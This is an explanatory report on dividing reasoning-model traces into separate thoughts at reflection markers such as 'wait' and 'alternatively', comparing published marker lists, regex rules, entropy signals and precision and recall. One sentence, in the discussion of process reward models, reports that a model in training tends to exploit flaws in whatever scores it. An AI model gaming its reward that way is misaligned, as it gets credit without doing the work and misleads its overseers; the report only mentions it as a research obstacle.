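# Reflection markers such as "wait" and "alternatively" as boundaries between thoughts in reasoning traces

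## What reasoning traces are and why they are divided

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long piece of reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Traces frequently contain reflection markers, which are words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", often at a check of earlier work or a change of approach. Researchers divide traces at these markers to count, score or rewrite the separate lines of reasoning, because traces have no headings or numbers to mark where each one begins.

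The first well-known reasoning model was o1, from September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced it as a model trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that can write a long internal chain of thought before it responds. Some papers, such as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), call these models "thinking models". An ordinary language model will also write out some steps if a user asks, but it usually follows a single approach and does not go back if that approach fails, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. A reasoning model tries several approaches and checks them.

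Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. A trace might run like this (the lines are invented):

> Okay, I need to count the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.
>
> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5.
>
> Hmm, so 33 + 20 = 53.
>
> Wait, 15 is in both lists. I counted it twice.
>
> The multiples of 15 are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That's 6, so 53 − 6 = 47.
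>
> Alternatively, I can count the numbers that aren't divisible by 3 or 5. Every run of 15 has 8 of those, and six runs make 48, so the answer would be 100 − 48 = 52.
>
> Wait, six runs of 15 only reach 90. From 91 to 100 there are 5 more, so the answer is 100 − 53 = 47, the same as before.

After this the model closes the trace and writes a short reply with the answer, 47.

A model produces all of this one token at a time. A token is a common word, a piece of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of them. At every position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

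$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If only three tokens could follow "53.", with logits of 3 for "So", 2 for "Wait" and 1 for "The", their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "Wait" before the draw would reduce its probability to less than 2%. Anyone who controls the sampling can therefore make a marker rarer or more common without retraining the model.

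Since the draw is random, the same question gives a different trace each time. A researcher can also keep the first part of a trace and let the model continue from there. Each continuation is called a rollout. If 20 rollouts start just after "53" in the invented trace and 15 of them end in 47, the chance of a right answer from that point is roughly 75%. In *Retro-Search*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) start rollouts at points where the model was about to switch to a new idea, to find out what happens if it continues with the old one.

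### Why a score needs a unit

If the answer at the end of a trace is wrong, training that looks only at the answer marks down the whole trace, including the parts that were sound. Process supervision judges the parts as well. Its usual instrument is a process reward model, a model that scores each intermediate step of a solution, where an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score of step $k$, for a question $q$ and a solution made of steps $s_1$ to $s_K$, as

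$$r_k = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

which is the same quantity that the 20 rollouts estimated. The reward for the solution is then a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{K-k}\, r_k$$

The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes early steps count for less than late ones.

Both formulas take the steps as given, so the result depends on how the text is divided. With $\gamma = 1$, a solution divided into ten steps that score 0.8 each gets a total of 8, while the same text divided into twenty steps with the same scores gets 16.

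Reasoning traces are harder to divide than solutions labeled "Step 1" and "Step 2", because they are long and have no such labels. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of trace per problem on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, wrote 711 tokens per problem on the same set and solved 24.7% of the problems, compared with 61.8% for R1. The traces lack labels because of the training. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a pair of tags around the trace, and deliberately put no other constraint on the text between the tags.

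DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave them up. The first reason in its report is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. The report also cites the difficulty of telling whether a step is correct and the tendency of a model in training to exploit flaws in whatever scores it. Other evidence suggests that deciding where to divide the reasoning is only part of the problem. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, describes attempts to reward steps divided at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit tags, with three sizes of model and two datasets. None gave a useful training signal. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of designing a reward for each step, since a workable reward for linear algebra looked quite different from one for logical inference.

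One can also train a model to label its own steps. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a "### Step" heading before each step and withholds the process and format rewards from any trace that breaks the pattern. This is reasonable for a model that is being trained anyway, but it doesn't help divide the traces that existing models already write.

### Tokens, sentences, steps and thoughts

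Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a reasoning step. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers divide model output and finds several families of method but no consensus. The candidate units differ mainly in size.

The token is the smallest unit and the only one with an exact boundary. It is the right unit for changing what a model writes next, because the model computes a logit for each possible next token. But a token is far too small to judge, since nobody can say whether "6" is good reasoning. A block of tokens is more useful. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts traces by a token budget to avoid relying on sentence ends or on words like "wait", though the resulting boundaries may have nothing to do with the content.

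Sentences at least have some meaning, but Belkhiter and colleagues object that a single step of mathematical reasoning often takes several of them. In the invented trace, for example, "That's 6" makes no sense without the list before it.

Most researchers define a step as the text between two blank lines, and this report does the same from here on. Models from different developers all insert blank lines unprompted, and a program can find them without interpreting the text. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), in which several models judge a trace and must cite the step where they see a defect, also requires the blank line to follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This requirement works better for code and long algebra, which contain many blank lines that don't end a thought.

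Steps of this kind are small. Belkhiter and colleagues divided the traces of a 14-billion-parameter offshoot of R1 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They got 469 steps per trace, each with about 28 tokens, or about one English sentence. On easy school problems, the same model wrote 14 steps. *StepWiser* (2025) notes that a model tends to put a blank line before and after an equation, which makes the equation a step by itself and gives a judge too little information. Marjanović and colleagues also found, from a close reading of R1's traces, that its line breaks do not reliably match units of thought.

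A thought is larger: a run of steps that follows one line of reasoning. (Usage varies. Marjanović and colleagues use "thought" for the whole trace.) Lu and colleagues write a trace as a series of thoughts and each thought as a series of steps,

$$T = \left\{ \{s_1^1, \dots, s_{k_1}^1\}, \{s_1^2, \dots, s_{k_2}^2\}, \dots, a \right\}$$

where the upper index numbers the thought, the lower index numbers the step within it, and $a$ is the answer. They find the steps by blank lines and the thoughts by markers.

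A thought is too large a unit for locating an arithmetic error, because one score covers all of its steps. Thoughts also vary greatly in length. In R1's traces, the first thought, in which the model breaks the problem down and reaches a provisional answer, is usually the longest, while some later ones last only a sentence or two. But some questions require units as large as thoughts. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) is about underthinking, the tendency of reasoning models to abandon promising lines of reasoning too early. Counting abandoned lines requires knowing where each one starts and stops, which can't be determined from a single step of 28 tokens.

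Some people have a strong language model read the trace and mark the boundaries. *Reasoning Jury* raises two objections to this method. The boundaries change when the same model is run on the same trace again, and the model may alter the text while copying it, so that the divided trace no longer matches the original. Searching for a word avoids both problems, takes little compute, and can be repeated exactly by anyone, but finding the word does not establish that a new thought begins there.

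### How "wait" became interesting

OpenAI kept o1's traces hidden, so outsiders had little to search at first. In late November 2024, the Qwen team at Alibaba released QwQ, an openly licensed model that the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described downloading and running himself. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Both models show their traces in full, and much of the early research on markers used one or the other, or smaller models trained on R1's output. Many of the strongest commercial models still gave outsiders no full traces to divide. Belkhiter and colleagues left out o3 and Claude 3.7 because those models show only summaries.

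DeepSeek drew attention to the word itself. Its report describes an "aha moment" in the training of R1-Zero. An early wording of the passage, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces, is about the model learning to give a problem more thinking time. In a later revision of the report the moment has a measurable sign, a sudden rise in the use of "wait". Three people had drawn up a list of ten reflective words, among them "wait", "but", "however", "mistake" and "check", and the count of these words grew five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" behaved differently from the list as a whole. It was nearly absent early on, appeared now and then between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. (A training step is one update of the model and has nothing to do with the steps of a trace.)

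DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. That may be right, but at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and responses promptly got longer. The report describes a rise in counts, and longer texts contain more of most words, so the added length may explain part of the late spike.

In the report's example of an aha moment, R1-Zero is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, rearranges, and after some further working writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and, in the lines that DeepSeek prints, starts the same method again by squaring both sides. Counting each "wait" gives three markers, but the passage contains only one reconsideration.

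### Three jobs for one set of words

Markers seem to do at least three things. Some express doubt or begin a check, some signal a change of strategy, and some are filler that has no effect on the reasoning.

"Hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" all appear in a trace that Marjanović and colleagues print, in which R1 works out how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 of blue and half as much white. "Hmm, let me try to figure this out step by step" comes at the start, before there is anything to doubt, and seems to be filler. The model soon reaches the correct answer, 3. "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" then begins a check, which gives 3 again. Later, "Alternatively" introduces another reading of the phrase "half that much", which the model rejects in the next sentence.

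"Wait" and "alternatively" can each serve more than one function, as in a longer trace from the same paper about seating eight people at a round table when three of them insist on sitting together. "Alternatively" first introduces a different method, fixing one person's seat, and the model moves from the right answer, 720, to a wrong one, 240. Many paragraphs later, "Alternatively" introduces a half-remembered formula, which the model drops almost at once with "Wait, perhaps not." Soon afterwards, "Wait" introduces a new way of breaking down the problem.

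Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style of thinking. Marjanović and colleagues warn that such curated data may explain much of R1's human-sounding language. A model that has learned to write "hmm" as a matter of style can do so even where nothing is in doubt.

The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 has the same difficulty. Splitting it at every "wait" and "alternatively" gives four pieces, and adding "hmm" to the list gives five. Yet the trace contains only two methods, counting the multiples and counting everything else, and both times "wait" corrects a slip within the current method. Whether a model switches thoughts too often, or whether a given thought deserved a reward, depends on which of these counts one accepts. The question to settle is therefore when a word marks a real boundary between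 thoughts.

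## How a marker rule splits a trace into thoughts

A marker rule is a list of reflection markers together with an instruction for where in the text a match counts as a boundary. Given both, a few lines of code can divide any trace into thoughts. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, set out such a procedure. They call the pieces "subthoughts", and use them to find out which answer a model would reach if it continued from the end of each one. In outline, the program does the following:

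1. It isolates the trace. Reasoning models write their working-out between two tags, and the program keeps only the text between them. Otherwise the reply to the user would end up inside the last thought.
2. It searches that text for every marker on the list.
3. If the rule restricts where a match counts, it drops the matches that fall elsewhere.
4. It cuts the text just before each remaining match, so the marker becomes the opening of the new thought.

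If nothing matches, the whole trace is one thought. Otherwise there is one more thought than there are accepted matches, because the first thought starts where the trace starts and needs no marker. (A trace may itself open with a marker, like the one in which R1 begins with "Hmm". Cutting there leaves an empty piece in front, which the program has to throw away.)

Hammoud and colleagues do the matching with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns that most programming languages support. For a rule with three markers that count only at the start of a paragraph, the pattern could be:

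```
(?=\n\n(?:Wait|Alternatively|Another)\b)
```

Here `\n\n` is a blank line, the vertical bars separate the alternatives, and `\b` requires the word to end there, so that "Waiting" does not match "Wait". The outer `(?=...)` makes the pattern match a position in the text and none of its characters, so splitting there deletes nothing. Joining the pieces gives back the original trace exactly, which Hammoud and colleagues write as

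$$T = s_1 \oplus s_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus s_n$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the subthoughts and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text.

Keeping the marker with the text that follows it matters most when a model has to continue from a boundary. Hammoud and colleagues give the model everything up to the end of a subthought and have it continue from there. Since the cut comes before "Wait", the model can write "Wait" again or continue the calculation. If the marker stayed at the end of the earlier piece, every continuation would follow an expression of doubt. Lu and colleagues start the rollouts of Retro-Search at the same kind of point.

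### Steps inside thoughts

The two-level notation of Lu and colleagues places steps inside thoughts, so it works only if every thought begins at the start of a step. When a marker appears in the middle of a paragraph, the program must either ignore it or split a step in two.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by first dividing the trace into steps at blank lines, then checking only how each step begins. A step that opens with a listed phrase starts a new thought, which continues until the next such step.

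Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, make the blank line part of the marker. They search for two line breaks followed by "Wait" instead of "Wait" alone. Their reason is that many reasoning models break their output into paragraphs anyway, so a word in that position is a more reliable sign of a boundary.

Lu and colleagues do not say whether a match has to open a paragraph. All of their keywords start with a capital letter, which suggests that they meant words that open a sentence, though not necessarily a paragraph. Their list includes both "Hmm" and "Hmmm". A plain text search for "Hmm" would also find "Hmmm", so the second entry is useful only if the program compares whole words.

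Details like these can change the result considerably. DeepSeek's example of an aha moment contains the words "Wait, wait. Wait." A search for "wait" anywhere, ignoring capitals, makes three cuts there, and two of the resulting thoughts are one word long. A case-sensitive search for "Wait" makes two cuts, and a search only at the start of paragraphs makes at most one. Similarly, if a list has both "But" and "Wait", and the program ignores capitals and position, the "But" in "But wait" becomes a thought by itself.

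### Published lists

Researchers made the lists below for different purposes. In *CoT-Evo*, for instance, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted places where they could cut a faulty trace and attach a better ending.

| Source | Markers | What one thought amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | But, Wait, Alternatively, However, Hmm, Hmmm, Not sure, Going back, Backtrack, Trace back, Another | Everything up to the next objection, hesitation, check or new approach |
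| Wang and colleagues | At the start of a paragraph: Wait, Alternatively, However, Not sure, Going back, Backtrack, Trace back, Another, But wait, But alternatively, But just to | A run of paragraphs up to the next explicit check or change of approach |
| Hammoud and colleagues | A fixed set of words and phrases, among them Wait, Alternatively and Hmm | Everything up to the next pause, correction, change of direction or move to another step |
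| Feng and colleagues | Transition keywords from an earlier paper on AI agents for science | A stretch that a model can judge and then keep or discard |
| Peng and colleagues | At the start of a step: phrases that announce a change of direction, such as "alternatively" and "another way" | A stretch of reasoning in one direction |

Wang and colleagues took eight of their eleven markers from Lu and colleagues' list. They replaced "But" with three longer phrases and left out "Hmm" and "Hmmm", because they found that models often use these words as filler.

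Hammoud and colleagues use a broader set of markers, which they describe as signs of reflection, correction, sequencing or the exploration of alternatives. Sequencing differs from the others, since a model that moves on to the next part of a calculation hasn't changed its approach. Some of their subthoughts may therefore be closer to steps than to thoughts, meaning single lines of reasoning.

Peng and colleagues try to split traces only where the reasoning changes direction. They use a different set of words later, when they make a model stay with a thought to see whether it leads to the right answer. At that stage they sharply reduce the logits of words such as "wait", "but" and "however". Using separate lists makes some sense, because a false match during splitting creates a thought that isn't there, while suppressing a word unnecessarily may do little harm. If the suppression list misses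 a word, though, the model can still use it to switch thoughts.

They also accept some boundaries that have no marker at all. Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P(v) \log P(v)$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. With natural logarithms, three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% have an entropy of about 0.83, while probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give about 0.11. Peng and colleagues open a new thought if the entropy is above a threshold both at the end of one step and at the beginning of the next. They set the threshold for each model separately, at the lowest candidate value for which at least 80% of the detected boundaries are real switches. In one of their examples, a model gets stuck on a geometry problem and then writes "Let me think about the coordinates...".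 None of their phrases appears there, but the entropy rises sharply around the break.

### The same trace under different rules

Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, and it writes this trace (again invented):

> Okay, the 20th odd number is 39.
>
> But 1 is odd too, so the list is 1, 3, ..., 39.
>
> Wait, is it 2·20−1 = 39? Yes.
>
> Hmm, pair them: ten pairs of 40 make 400.
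>
> Another way is n² = 400.

Each of the five paragraphs is one step. The next table gives the number of the thought each step belongs to. For Hammoud and colleagues and Peng and colleagues, it uses only the example markers named above.

| Step opens with | Lu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hammoud and colleagues: "wait", "alternatively", "hmm" | Peng and colleagues: "alternatively", "another way" |
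|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| But | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hmm | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Another | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With the list from Retro-Search, every step after the first opens a new thought, so there are five thoughts of one step each. The paragraph-initial list gives three thoughts, because "But 1 is" matches none of the longer phrases with "But" and "Hmm" is not on the list. In the two-level notation, with $a$ for the answer, that division is

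$$T = \left\{ \{s_1^1, s_2^1\}, \{s_1^2, s_2^2\}, \{s_1^3\}, a \right\}$$

Splitting the trace at the two phrases from Peng and colleagues gives two thoughts, though their entropy test might add more, based on probabilities that the text does not contain. Depending on the rule, the average thought has 1, 1.7 or 2.5 steps, and the model switches thoughts four times, twice or once. The same trace could therefore look like underthinking under one rule but not another.

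Two rules can give the same number of thoughts but divide the trace differently. Splitting at "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" also gives three thoughts, but it groups the pairing method with the formula, while Wang and colleagues' list groups it with the check on 39. A person reading the trace would probably find three thoughts too. The first would cover the three steps that establish which numbers to add, the second the step that adds them in pairs, and the third the step that adds them by formula. None of the four rules produces this division. The paragraph-initial list gives the right number of thoughts but misplaces one boundary, because "Hmm" happens to introduce a real change of method in this trace.

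The number of thoughts also depends on layout, even when the reasoning is the same. If the model had left out the blank line before "Wait", the trace would have four steps, and the paragraph-initial list would give only two thoughts. The Retro-Search list would still give five if a match counts anywhere, but four if it has to open a paragraph.

A count of thoughts therefore can't be interpreted without the rule that produced it. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a set of real traces, which had an average of 22.5 segments with their own list and 33.5 with the list from Retro-Search. Lu and colleagues report an average of 35.3 keywords per trace for R1 in their training data, and 85.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. Those two figures are comparable if both models use the words in the same way. Comparing either of them with 22.5 would mix a difference between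 models with a difference between rules.

The smaller model used more than twice as many keywords as R1 and its traces contained more thoughts, but those thoughts were almost as long, with an average of 3.7 steps compared with R1's 3.8. Keyword counts alone would have suggested that the smaller model's thoughts were much shorter.

### Cutting and recombining traces

For some purposes, where the boundaries fall matters more than how many there are. Feng and colleagues produce traces from which small models can learn to answer chemistry and biology questions. Copying strong models' traces is risky because even those models often reason badly about such questions. Feng and colleagues' method, CoT-Evo, instead treats the traces for one question as a population in a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects good candidates, alters or combines them, and drops the weakest.

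Each population has six traces, from several reasoning models and from an ordinary model with different prompts, and the process runs for up to five rounds. A trace scores 1 if its final answer is right, with up to 0.3 more for a suitable length and up to 0.5 for correct use of scientific knowledge. Feng and colleagues recombine a trace only if its final answer is wrong. They take a second trace from the population to serve as the provider of better ideas, and proceed in three stages:

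1. Transition keywords divide a trace into thoughts, and a model picks the end of the last reasonable thought. Feng and colleagues call this the binding point.
2. The model lists the steps and facts that the provider contains and the faulty trace lacks.
3. The model keeps the text up to the binding point and writes a new continuation that uses the listed information.

They write the new trace as

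$$t' = t_o[:\mathcal{B}] + \mathcal{C}_r(t_o[:\mathcal{B}], \mathcal{I})$$

where $t_o$ is the faulty trace, $\mathcal{B}$ the binding point, $\mathcal{I}$ the borrowed information and $\mathcal{C}_r$ the model that does the rewriting. If that model is a reasoning model, they also insert a sentence at the start of its trace that tells it to switch to a new thought when it receives information from outside. The join is then a thought boundary by design.

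A faulty trace might list the odd numbers from 1 to 39 correctly but count nine pairs instead of ten, each summing to 40, and get 360. Recombination would keep the list and discard the pairing. If the provider contained the formula n², the new trace could go straight from the list to 400.

The role of the markers is not entirely clear. In their formulas, Feng and colleagues look for the binding point in the provider but then apply it to the faulty trace, where that position has no meaning. In their printed prompt, they instead ask the model to copy out the first sentence at which the reasoning goes wrong and never recovers, without mentioning keywords or boundaries between thoughts. They probably mean to cut the faulty trace at its own last sound point. But if a model chooses that point sentence by sentence, the keywords have little effect on where the trace is cut.

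On BioProBench, a test about laboratory protocols in biology, three small models scored 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points lower when trained on traces made without recombination. They scored 3.1 to 4.4 points lower without mutation, in which a model rewrites a single trace to add detail, remove repetition or correct its logic. Recombination seems to help, but these experiments don't isolate the effect of cutting at markers because they remove the whole operation. Testing that effect would require keeping recombination and choosing the cuts another way.

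### Why researchers use marker rules

Marker rules are popular mainly because they take almost no work to apply. Lu and colleagues worked with 40,000 mathematics questions. At 35 keywords per trace, R1's answers to that many questions contain about 1.4 million possible boundaries, far too many for people to mark by hand. An ordinary computer can search that much text quickly without a language model.

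Dividing the traces takes almost no computing compared with other parts of the same research. To decide whether a single segment breaks off unfinished, Wang and colleagues let an 8-billion-parameter model reason for up to 2,000 tokens, and gave it a second attempt if it had not reached a verdict. They also used a 7-billion-parameter model to calculate how much each token in a trace contributes to the answer. This took about 7 hours on a graphics processor for a training set of 817 questions, compared with 8 hours for a full training run of the same model.

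A marker rule splits a given trace the same way every time, so a second team can check the first team's counts or apply the rule to another model. To do this, the team needs the full rule, including the list of words, whether a match counts in mid-paragraph, and whether capitals matter.

A marker rule can also run while the model is still writing. If markers count only at the start of a paragraph, the program waits for a blank line and checks the next few words. It can recognize "Alternatively" after one word and "But just to" after three. Because it does not need to see the rest of the thought, it can intervene as soon as the model switches. It can even act slightly earlier, by lowering the logit of "Wait" before the software samples the first token of the new paragraph. A judge that reads finished traces cannot intervene during writing. Entropy is available during writing, but only to someone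 with access to the model's probabilities, whereas a marker rule also works on traces saved as plain text.

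## Telling a change of thought from a habit of speech

A marker rule can wrongly split a trace where the reasoning carries on as before, because the model wrote "Hmm" out of habit or "Wait" before a quick check. It can also miss a change of approach made without any of the listed words. On the trace about the first 20 odd numbers, each of the four rules made at least one of these errors.

Two standard measures keep the errors apart. Precision is the share of a rule's cuts that fall at real changes of thought, and recall is the share of real changes that the rule finds. With $C$ correct cuts, $F$ false cuts and $M$ missed changes,

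$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+F} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

The table below shows how the four rules score on that trace. It treats the human reader's division as correct, with one change of thought before "Hmm" and one before "Another".

| Rule | Cuts before | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | But, Wait, Hmm, Another | 50% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Wait, Another | 50% | 50% |
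| Hammoud and colleagues (three example markers) | Wait, Hmm | 50% | 50% |
| Peng and colleagues (two example phrases) | Another | 100% | 50% |

Dividing the number of cuts by the number of real changes gives

$$\frac{C+F}{C+M} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

so a rule finds the right number of changes whenever its precision and recall are equal, even if both are poor. Wang and colleagues' list is an example. A misplaced cut may not matter to someone who only wants to count switches, but it does to someone who wants to reward or delete a particular thought.

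Plain accuracy would be a bad measure of how well a program finds changes of thought, because most steps continue the current thought. A trace of 469 steps has 468 places where the thought could change. If it changes at 20 of them, a program that never marks a change is right 96% of the time.

To calculate precision or recall, someone has to read the traces and decide where the thoughts change, which depends on how a thought is defined. The cut before "Wait" in the odd-number trace is correct if a check counts as a new thought, but wrong if only a new approach does.

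### Filtering the markers with a language model

One way to avoid false cuts is to have a language model read each marker in context. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* first collected expressions that signalled a shift in thought in responses by QwQ-32B-Preview. It then used Llama-3.3-70B to find every occurrence of such expressions in each response and decide whether it marked a real change or was only a pattern of style. The paper cut the text only where Llama found a real change.

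Context helps because the same word can introduce either a new approach or a routine check. In R1's trace about eight people at a round table, "Wait" once introduces a new way of breaking down the problem. A list of markers has to include "Wait" to catch this change, but it then also splits the trace at every routine check that starts with the word. A model that reads the surrounding text could in principle split only where the approach changes.

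But the filter mainly improves precision. It removes matches, so it can't recover a switch that contains none of the expressions, unless Llama treats similar wording as a match. It can also lower recall by rejecting a real switch.

It is unclear how often Llama was right, because the paper's account of the filter gives neither precision nor recall for the boundaries. The accuracies it reports, 82.9% and 81.8%, are for a different judge, a pair of models trained on R1's output that decide whether a thought could lead to the correct answer. The team tested that pair on the last thought of each of 90 responses (35 correct, 55 incorrect) to AIME problems. The test did not measure whether those thoughts began in the right place.

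Errors in the boundaries may not be equally common in right and wrong answers, which would make them matter more. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely models were to write particular words straight after a blank line. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in traces that ended in a right answer and 25.8% in those that ended in a wrong one. For "Alternatively", the figures were 3.7% and 9.0%.

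Suppose that every "Wait" in both groups is only a check, and that a filter mistakenly counts a fifth of them as switches. It would add about three false switches per 100 new paragraphs in right traces and five in wrong ones. Wrong answers would then appear to involve more switching, even if the model changed its approach equally often in both. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* uses its boundaries to compare switching in right and wrong answers, so such errors could inflate the difference it reports by an unknown amount.

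### Adding the model's uncertainty as a second signal

Instead of filtering false matches from a list, as the Llama filter does, Peng and colleagues start with a very cautious list and look elsewhere for the switches it misses. Their nine phrases are "alternatively", "think differently", and "another" followed by "way", "thought", "approach", "method", "solution", "technique" or "strategy". The list omits "wait", "but" and "hmm". It should produce few false cuts, but it will miss many changes of thought that a model introduces in other words, such as "Let me think about the coordinates..." in the geometry example.

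Their second signal is entropy above a threshold on both sides of a blank line, and either signal is enough to make a cut. The idea is that a model is less certain about its next word when it is replanning than when it is partway through a calculation. Requiring high entropy on both sides probably helps, because many words can open a new paragraph ("So", "Then", "Now") even when the reasoning continues.

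The threshold is 2.2 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, 1.9 for a 14-billion-parameter model trained the same way, and 1.3 for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, reasoning models from Alibaba. With natural logarithms, an entropy of $H$ corresponds to an even choice among $e^H$ tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to about nine equally likely tokens and 1.3 to fewer than four. The earlier example with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% has an entropy of 0.83, which is below all of these thresholds.

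To set the thresholds, Peng and colleagues took 60 responses per model from their training pool and tried candidate values from the lowest upward. People judged whether each detected boundary was a real change of direction, and a language model judged only the ambiguous cases. Peng and colleagues stopped at the first threshold where at least 80% of the detected boundaries were real, since a higher one would only have removed boundaries.

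This is better evidence than an unchecked list, but the detector's recall is unknown because nobody counted the real switches it missed. With a precision of 80%, the detector would report the right number of switches if its recall were also 80%, but only half the right number if its recall were 40%. Precision may also be somewhat lower than 80% on new traces, because that figure comes from the same 60 responses used to set the threshold.

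Peng and colleagues also tested each signal's contribution, but only indirectly. They used the detected thoughts to train models to stay with promising lines of reasoning, then repeated the training with one signal removed. The table gives accuracy and average response length on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems).

| Model and signals | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
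|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 82.0% | 4,385 | 27.5% | 11,273 |
| 1.5B, both signals | 83.6% | 2,691 | 30.8% | 7,577 |
| 1.5B, entropy only | 82.2% | 2,609 | 29.2% | 8,316 |
| 1.5B, phrases only | 83.4% | 3,554 | 28.7% | 8,199 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 91.4% | 4,724 | 62.1% | 10,895 |
| Qwen3-8B, both signals | 93.4% | 2,139 | 64.6% | 7,640 |
| Qwen3-8B, entropy only | 93.4% | 3,528 | 63.3% | 9,712 |
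| Qwen3-8B, phrases only | 93.0% | 3,642 | 62.9% | 9,685 |

The clearest difference is in length. With either signal removed, Qwen3-8B wrote at least 65% more tokens on MATH-500 than with both. Accuracy differed little. Peng and colleagues ran AIME eight times, for 240 answers in total, so the gap between 64.6% and 63.3% is three answers.

These results suggest that the two signals mark different useful boundaries, but they don't show how many of the boundaries are right. Removing a signal also changes the number and length of the thoughts, and therefore which training examples the method produces. Either change could affect the trained model even if every boundary were correct.

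The threshold also matters more than Peng and colleagues suggest. They describe the method as not highly sensitive to it, which seems fair for accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored between 92.6% and 93.4% on MATH-500 with thresholds of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. But its responses averaged 3,458, 2,139 and 3,548 tokens respectively. Moving the threshold from 1.3 by 0.3 in either direction lost about half of the saving and made responses almost as long as they were with no entropy signal. Response length varied much less for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems, with averages between 2,691 and 2,987 tokens.

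### "Wait" before and after the answer is settled

A marker that doesn't begin a new thought may still do something useful. Hwang and colleagues tried to separate two uses of "wait" by looking at when the model becomes able to give the right answer. They cut a trace short at successive points, prompted the model to answer at once, and calculated the probability that it would produce the correct digits $d_1, \dots, d_T$:

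$$P(d_1) \times P(d_2 \mid d_1) \times \cdots \times P(d_T \mid d_1, \dots, d_{T-1})$$

If the answer is 47, and the model gives "4" a probability of 90% and then "7" a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

In traces that reach the right answer, this probability usually rises suddenly rather than gradually. At each point in the trace, Hwang and colleagues subtract the average over the four preceding steps from the average over the four following ones. They call the point where the difference is largest the probability jump. A "wait" before the jump is a rethink "wait", and one after it is a recall "wait". Typical examples are "Wait, but actually ..." before the jump and "Wait, but let me double-check ..." after it.

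This is not a test for changes of thought. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the jump would probably come where the model corrects for counting 15 twice. That would make the "Wait" that opens this correction a rethink "wait", and the later one, which corrects the count of the remaining numbers, a recall "wait". Neither changes the method, which changes only at "Alternatively", after the jump. One of Hwang and colleagues' examples of rethinking, "Wait, that's interesting. So ...", continues the current line of thought.

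Their division does show that two models can use the same word with very different results. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output with s1.1-32B, which has the same base model but learned from about 1,000 example traces instead of roughly 800,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s. Yet a rethink "wait" in the R1-trained model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% in the answer's probability within the next 384 tokens. Hwang and colleagues think that s1.1-32B picked up the frequency of such words without learning when to use them, which would make many of its "wait"s a habit of speech.

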